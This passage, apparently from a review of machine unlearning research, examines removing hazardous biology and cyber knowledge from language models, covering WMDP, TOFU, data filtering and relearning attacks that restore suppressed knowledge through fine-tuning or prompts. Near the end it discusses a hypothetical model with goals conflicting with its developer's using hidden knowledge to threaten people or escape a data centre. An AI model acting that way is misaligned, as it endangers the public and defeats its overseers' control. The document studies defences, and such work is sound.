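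The results on WMDP are less striking. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and multiplied its weights by 0.75 before the repair. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to seven kinds of attack, on both biology and cybersecurity. But it lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88% on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between forgetting and general ability. The team suspects the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. That is plausible given the results on the smaller models, but it remains to be shown on a model of useful size. The classifiers had the same difficulty, since damage protects against relearning but only a long repair restores the lost accuracy.

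### Leaving the text out from the start

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch without the hazardous text. These models are the closest equivalent to the retrained model that researchers use as the reference for classifiers, but the method isn't unlearning, because the models never learn the material.

Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for technical terms taken from the WMDP biology papers. About 91% of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged, and they pass without further checks. The second stage uses a small language model to select which of the flagged documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. They also tried a stricter version that removes every document flagged in the first stage, which was 8% to 9% of all documents.

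Several models with 6.9 billion weights were trained on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and one without. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a model can beat the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. They therefore kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't answer correctly from the options alone. They also made a version that doesn't show the options and instead compares the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version.

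The team then trained the models on the WMDP biology papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods. Those methods included Circuit Breakers, with and without an extra stage of training against disturbed activations, similar to TAR.

Training on Wikipedia articles gave an even clearer contrast. It quickly undid Circuit Breakers but left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, because unrelated training can't restore what a model never learned. Siddiqui and colleagues had seen the same contrast between unlearned and retrained classifiers.

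However, 10,000 steps is a small amount of training. The attack used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the original training and took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect good training text to be the greater obstacle, since WMDP and its texts cost over $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. They don't know how much of that material an attacker would need.

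Filtering also did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the model was both trained further and given the abstracts. Someone with the right paper could read it without a model's help, so this matters most where the model also supplies the skill to apply it.

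Teaching the models false biology didn't help either. The team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then mixed the altered versions into the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false text still taught them what biology questions look like.

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude without precise information, whereas a scientific fact comes from a few documents.

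The models in these experiments were also weak for their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP biology, and didn't train any of the models to follow instructions. A stronger model might work out more of the missing material from the ordinary biology it still knows.

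## Where does the comparison between image classifiers and language models fail?

Unlearning hazardous knowledge, like filtering it from training data, requires deciding which texts are hazardous. A company can list the photographs of everyone who asked to be deleted, but nobody can make a similar list of the knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

### A list of photographs or a field of knowledge

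Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers use one word for two tasks. They call the removal of particular training examples "untraining". They reserve "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set may be only a sample. The standard definition compares the model with $A(D \setminus S)$, the result of training on everything except the forget set $S$. For a concept, they write $S^{\text{full}}$ for all the training examples that express it, and the aim becomes

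$$U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}}),$$

where $\approx$ means that the two procedures produce nearly the same spread of models. The unlearning method receives only $S$ but has to undo the effect of all of $S^{\text{full}}$.

Suppose a classifier has trained on hundreds of circles and the forget set contains two of them. A model retrained without those two still recognises circles, so a model that has perfectly unlearned the two should recognise circles too. Removing the concept of a circle would mean the model fails on every circle.

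With images, researchers can make the two tasks identical by deleting a whole category, because the labels show which pictures belong to it. Hazardous biology has no such label, and Triantafillou and colleagues accept that nobody may be able to specify $S^{\text{full}}$ in practice and that a partial forget set doesn't determine which concept it represents. A set of papers on one family of viruses could represent that family, virology or technical writing about biology.

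Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, give the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as an example of data that a developer could reasonably remove. But they point out that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, and removing all high-school chemistry would go too far. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), unlearning can damage legitimate science because hazardous and harmless tasks share vocabulary and reasoning.

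*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) measured how much raising the error on the forget set also raises the error on the data to keep. The effect was strong for random training examples and for facts about invented authors, but weak for a whole class, so the size of the target doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. Hazardous knowledge is as broad as a class but has no clear boundary, so good results on forgetting a whole image class are probably a poor guide to removing it.

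### How good do the stand-in texts have to be?

Researchers use stand-in texts instead, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a paper from November 2026, still relies on those supplied with WMDP.

A forget set used as a stand-in for what a model knows can omit things the model learned or include things it never learned. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of both errors using 20 fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark. The model had learned ten facts about each author, but the forget set listed only five. Gradient ascent on the listed facts lowered the model's average probability for those answers from 0.995 to 0.312. The omitted facts about the same authors were affected little more than facts about unrelated authors, with average probabilities falling to 0.624 and 0.658.

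The team then added five facts per author that the model had never learned. This barely helped with the listed facts, whose probability ended at 0.292, but it lowered the probability for unrelated authors to 0.412. Because the model had no knowledge of the added facts to erase, the extra training mostly disturbed weights it used for other answers. These experiments used plain gradient ascent, so the damage was probably greater than a better method would cause.

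Forgetting can also spread well beyond the listed texts. Li and colleagues' RMU model did worse on ordinary virology as well as on the WMDP questions. Staying close to the examples is an advantage for a deletion request, but removing hazardous knowledge requires some spreading, because a method that stays close will miss hazardous facts that nobody listed. A method that generalises will also damage harmless related knowledge.

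Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, tested whether experts need to choose the texts for the forget set. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, only the name of a field, such as "biosecurity". The model divided the field into ten subfields and wrote 20 bullet points on each subfield for each of four levels of reader, from elementary school to PhD, making 800 in total. It then wrote five textbook chapters for each bullet point. The 20,000 longest sentences became the forget set.

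The team compared this set with the WMDP texts on two models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, using three unlearning methods. Their score is half the percentage fall in WMDP accuracy minus half the average percentage fall on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and trivia. For example, a fall from 67.5% to 30.9% on WMDP is a 54% reduction, which adds 27 points, and a 5% loss of general ability subtracts about 2.6. The table shows the results for biology, with accuracies in per cent.

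| Model and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, expert texts | Accuracy after, generated textbook | Score, expert texts | Score, generated textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 67.5 | 30.9 | 30.9 | 24.5 | 22.4 |
| Mistral, Representation Rerouting | 67.5 | 28.0 | 31.8 | 29.4 | 21.5 |
| Mistral, ELM | 67.5 | 32.3 | 34.0 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 71.0 | 27.8 | 49.2 | 28.4 | 15.5 |
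| Llama 3, Representation Rerouting | 71.0 | 29.2 | 37.7 | 26.3 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3, ELM | 71.0 | 56.7 | 45.0 | 7.4 | 12.6 |

The expert texts scored higher than the generated sets in five of the six biology cases, so Zhu and colleagues are generous in describing the two as comparable. The description fits cybersecurity better, where the two scored within a point of each other in four cases. In another cybersecurity case, the expert texts did far worse, cutting Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 50.2% to 3.7%.

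The generated text could work better than the original. When RMU was used with excerpts from the Harry Potter novels to make Llama 3 forget the books, the model's score on a quiz about them fell from 75.6% to 36.8%, but its mathematics score also fell from 75.3% to 20.6%. With a generated textbook about the books, the quiz score fell to 26.2% and the mathematics score only to 73.3%. One plausible reason is that a novel is mostly ordinary English, whereas a textbook states the facts directly. A cruder approach, using a list of key biosecurity facts written by GPT-4o-mini, left the WMDP accuracy of Llama 3 with RMU unchanged at 71.2%.

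So the exact texts matter less when removing a field of knowledge than when fulfilling a deletion request, where a generated photograph of someone else would be useless. But these experiments still involved experts, who had written the WMDP questions the team used to choose each method's settings. A developer who wanted to remove a new field from a model could quickly generate a textbook, but would still have no good test of whether the unlearning had worked or where it should have stopped.

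*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) specifies only what the model should keep, so it needs no list of hazards. The method has the model generate text and trains it to spread its predictions evenly on that text, while preserving its performance on a chosen set. This could suit a model with one narrow job. For a general assistant, it replaces the problem of listing every hazard with that of listing everything worth keeping.

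### Inventing authors to get a retrained model

Without a list of hazardous examples, nobody can train the reference model that lacks them. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data come closest, but training a new one for every experiment would take far too much computation. TOFU avoids this problem by using facts that a model can't have learned before.

To build *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. In a first attempt, most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980 and wrote books with words like "echoes" and "whispers" in the titles. A model could have guessed such details without learning them, so the team fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance and took words for the titles from real books.

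TOFU fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. It used a model fine-tuned on only the other authors as the retrained model for comparison.

The comparison uses a *truth ratio* for each question $q$,

$$R = \frac{\text{mean}_{\,\text{wrong answers } w}\; P(w \mid q)^{1/|w|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}},$$

where $\tilde{a}$ is a reworded version of the correct answer and the exponents adjust for the length of each answer in tokens. If a model gives the wrong answers an average of 0.1 and the right one 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. A model that knows nothing about the author has little reason to prefer the right answer, so its ratio should be closer to 1. Rewording the answer matters because fine-tuning makes the exact original wording unusually likely.

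The team then compared the two models' ratios over the whole forget set with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is the forgetting score. A value below 0.05 means the test distinguishes the unlearned model from the reference.

None of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried, which included gradient ascent and gradient difference, scored above 0.01 when Llama-2-7B had to forget two authors. Two authors supply only 40 questions, too few to reveal a small difference, so the models must have differed quite clearly from one never trained on those authors. With larger forget sets, some models passed but had become unusable. A model that writes gibberish gives right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities, so its truth ratios can resemble those of a model never trained on the authors. Maini and colleagues therefore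 report usefulness alongside forgetting.

TOFU gives language models the same kind of reference that image classifiers have, but only for an artificial task. The model learns the facts in five passes of fine-tuning, and they appear nowhere else in its training. TOFU also supplies the exact forget and retain sets. Maini and colleagues call finding the forget set one of the two main challenges of real unlearning, and think a suitable retain set is just as hard to find. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning in language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) add that a model tends to lose recently fine-tuned facts under any further training, so some of the forgetting may have little to do with the unlearning method. The birthday results in the split-fact test also suggested that fine-tuned facts are easier to remove.

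TOFU is nevertheless widely used, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for language models. It is a reasonable test of what it was designed for, deleting a private person who appears in a handful of documents, but it is weak evidence about removing knowledge of virology.

### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Even a perfect reference model might not behave as its developer hopes, because a language model can use information in the prompt that was never in its training data, an ability called *in-context learning*. An image classifier assigns each picture one of a fixed set of labels, and the picture can't teach it a new category.

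*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses an example about animals to show how a prompt can restore knowledge that was removed from a language model. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras, so a user can describe a tiger in the prompt and the model can reason about tigers again. Better unlearning methods cannot prevent this, because the same would happen with a model that had never learned about tigers. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They add that filters also have limits, partly because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

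The paper contains no experiments, but the filtered biology models support part of its argument because they could use abstracts included in the prompt. They showed little sign of inferring missing facts on their own, though a more capable model would probably infer more.

How much removed knowledge a model could infer probably depends on the subject. In the essay *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger (2024), who helped design the split-fact test, considers biology, and virology in particular, very hard to rediscover from scratch. Roger thinks a model with enough time to think could probably rediscover known types of software vulnerability. This seems right, because many facts about viruses come from laboratory work, while a model can find a software flaw by reading and running code. If so, removal would protect against biological misuse for longer than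 against cyberattacks.

Image generators can infer excluded content from permitted data. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, a generator trained only on openly licensed images, with no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw something very like him because the data included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World.

Bogen and colleagues also consider a user who got dangerous instructions elsewhere. The model might help by explaining a step the user doesn't understand, or by supplying one detail that is harmless on its own. Unlearning can't prevent this unless it removes ordinary chemistry. WMDP wouldn't detect it either, because it consists of multiple-choice questions rather than open-ended exchanges. A score near 25% is therefore evidence that a model can't supply the knowledge itself, but not that it can't help someone who has part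 of it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) likewise concludes that unlearning can't be a complete solution, because some knowledge has both good and bad uses.

### When a visible gap does no harm

For privacy, a model can forget too much, because U-LiRA can detect a deleted example from an unusually bad prediction. For hazardous knowledge, only the knowledge that remains counts as a failure to forget. If the reference model would score 30% on a set of hazardous questions, scores of 20% and 40% are equally wrong when the goal is to imitate retraining, but 20% is better when the goal is to prevent misuse.

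A developer can therefore push forgetting past the reference until it does too much damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, and a test such as TOFU's p-value can penalise a model for a difference that doesn't matter.

Shumailov and colleagues note that when a model refuses to give a particular chemical recipe, a malicious user can take the refusal as a sign that the recipe is worth pursuing. If a model answers questions about most items on a list but fails on a few, the user can infer that those few are dangerous. Unlearning a whole field reveals less, because the gap points only to the field, but it also deprives legitimate users of more useful knowledge.

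### Does the knowledge have to leave the weights?

Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by their goal. They class filters, refusal training and RMU as attempts to suppress knowledge, and gradient ascent and its variants as attempts to remove it. They argue that even these removal methods mostly suppress knowledge.

Some of the evidence comes from an experiment with three groups of TOFU-style authors: some the model had to forget, some it had to keep and some it had not seen in training. Before unlearning, the model's activations were similar for all three groups. Unlearning moved the activations for the forgotten authors far from those for the other two groups, which stayed close together. A model that had forgotten those authors should have treated them like the unseen ones, so this model still recognised them and had learned to respond badly when they appeared.

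Ren and colleagues think suppression may be enough for a commercial product as long as the model doesn't reproduce the material under expected conditions of use. They say it can even be the better choice if it meets the practical requirements, but that removal should remain a central goal of research. On policy, Bogen and colleagues similarly write that in many cases the people concerned care about what a system outputs, so a reasonable effort at suppression may satisfy them. A filter also needs some knowledge of the forbidden subject to recognise it, so removing that knowledge from every part of a system could make the system less safe.

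This position is strongest when a company runs the model on its own computers, keeps the weights secure, and faces its main threat from users. The company can then add filters, watch for misuse and correct failures it discovers. But if it lets customers fine-tune the model, it gives them some of the power that testers have in relearning tests.

Publishing the weights takes away most of these protections. As Bogen and colleagues note, an open-weight model can't include system-level filters, so each developer who uses it has to add them. Someone with bad intentions will leave them out, and brief training restores most of what RMU suppressed. The case for removing hazardous knowledge from published models is therefore hard to dispute, although removal alone doesn't stop a user from adding it back.

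Roger's essay extends the case to models that stay private, for two reasons. First, users could extract suppressed knowledge with a prompt that nobody has thought of yet, but no prompt can extract facts that the weights don't contain. Second, a model whose goals conflicted with its developer's might use knowledge that it doesn't show in tests. Roger argues that such a model would find it harder to threaten people with a biological weapon if it knew no biology, or to break out of a data centre if most of the software vulnerabilities it knew about were false. Developers could train several versions of a model and give each only the specialist knowledge its work requires, keeping knowledge of vulnerabilities, for example, in a model used for cyber defence but not in one that writes reports.

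Suppression is poorly suited to this purpose because it relies on the model continuing to behave as it did in testing. But Roger reports no experiment in which a model used suppressed knowledge against its developer, so this part of the case is a precaution against what future models might do. It also depends on removal methods that worked poorly when the essay appeared.

A reader of the essay questioned whether the split-fact test demands too much. After everything about Harry Potter is removed, what the model still knows might hint at what is missing, so a little training on related facts would let it infer the rest. Roger replied that an attacker, or the model itself, might be able to reconstruct the missing facts too, so a model that recovers them this easily offers little assurance. This reply is persuasive for security, where it doesn't matter whether the facts were stored or could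 be reconstructed, but less persuasive as a definition of removal, because a retrained image classifier can also regain part of a category it never learned.

Roger accepts that removing knowledge has limits even if it works. Removal can't let a model help students with hacking exercises while preventing it from helping criminals, because both use the same knowledge. It also can't stop a model from rediscovering facts or learning them from the prompt, and Roger expects this weakness to grow as models improve. Roger therefore recommends combining removal with monitoring of models' reasoning while models are dangerous but still have difficulty rediscovering the missing knowledge. Roger doesn't expect removal to contain a model far more intelligent than people.
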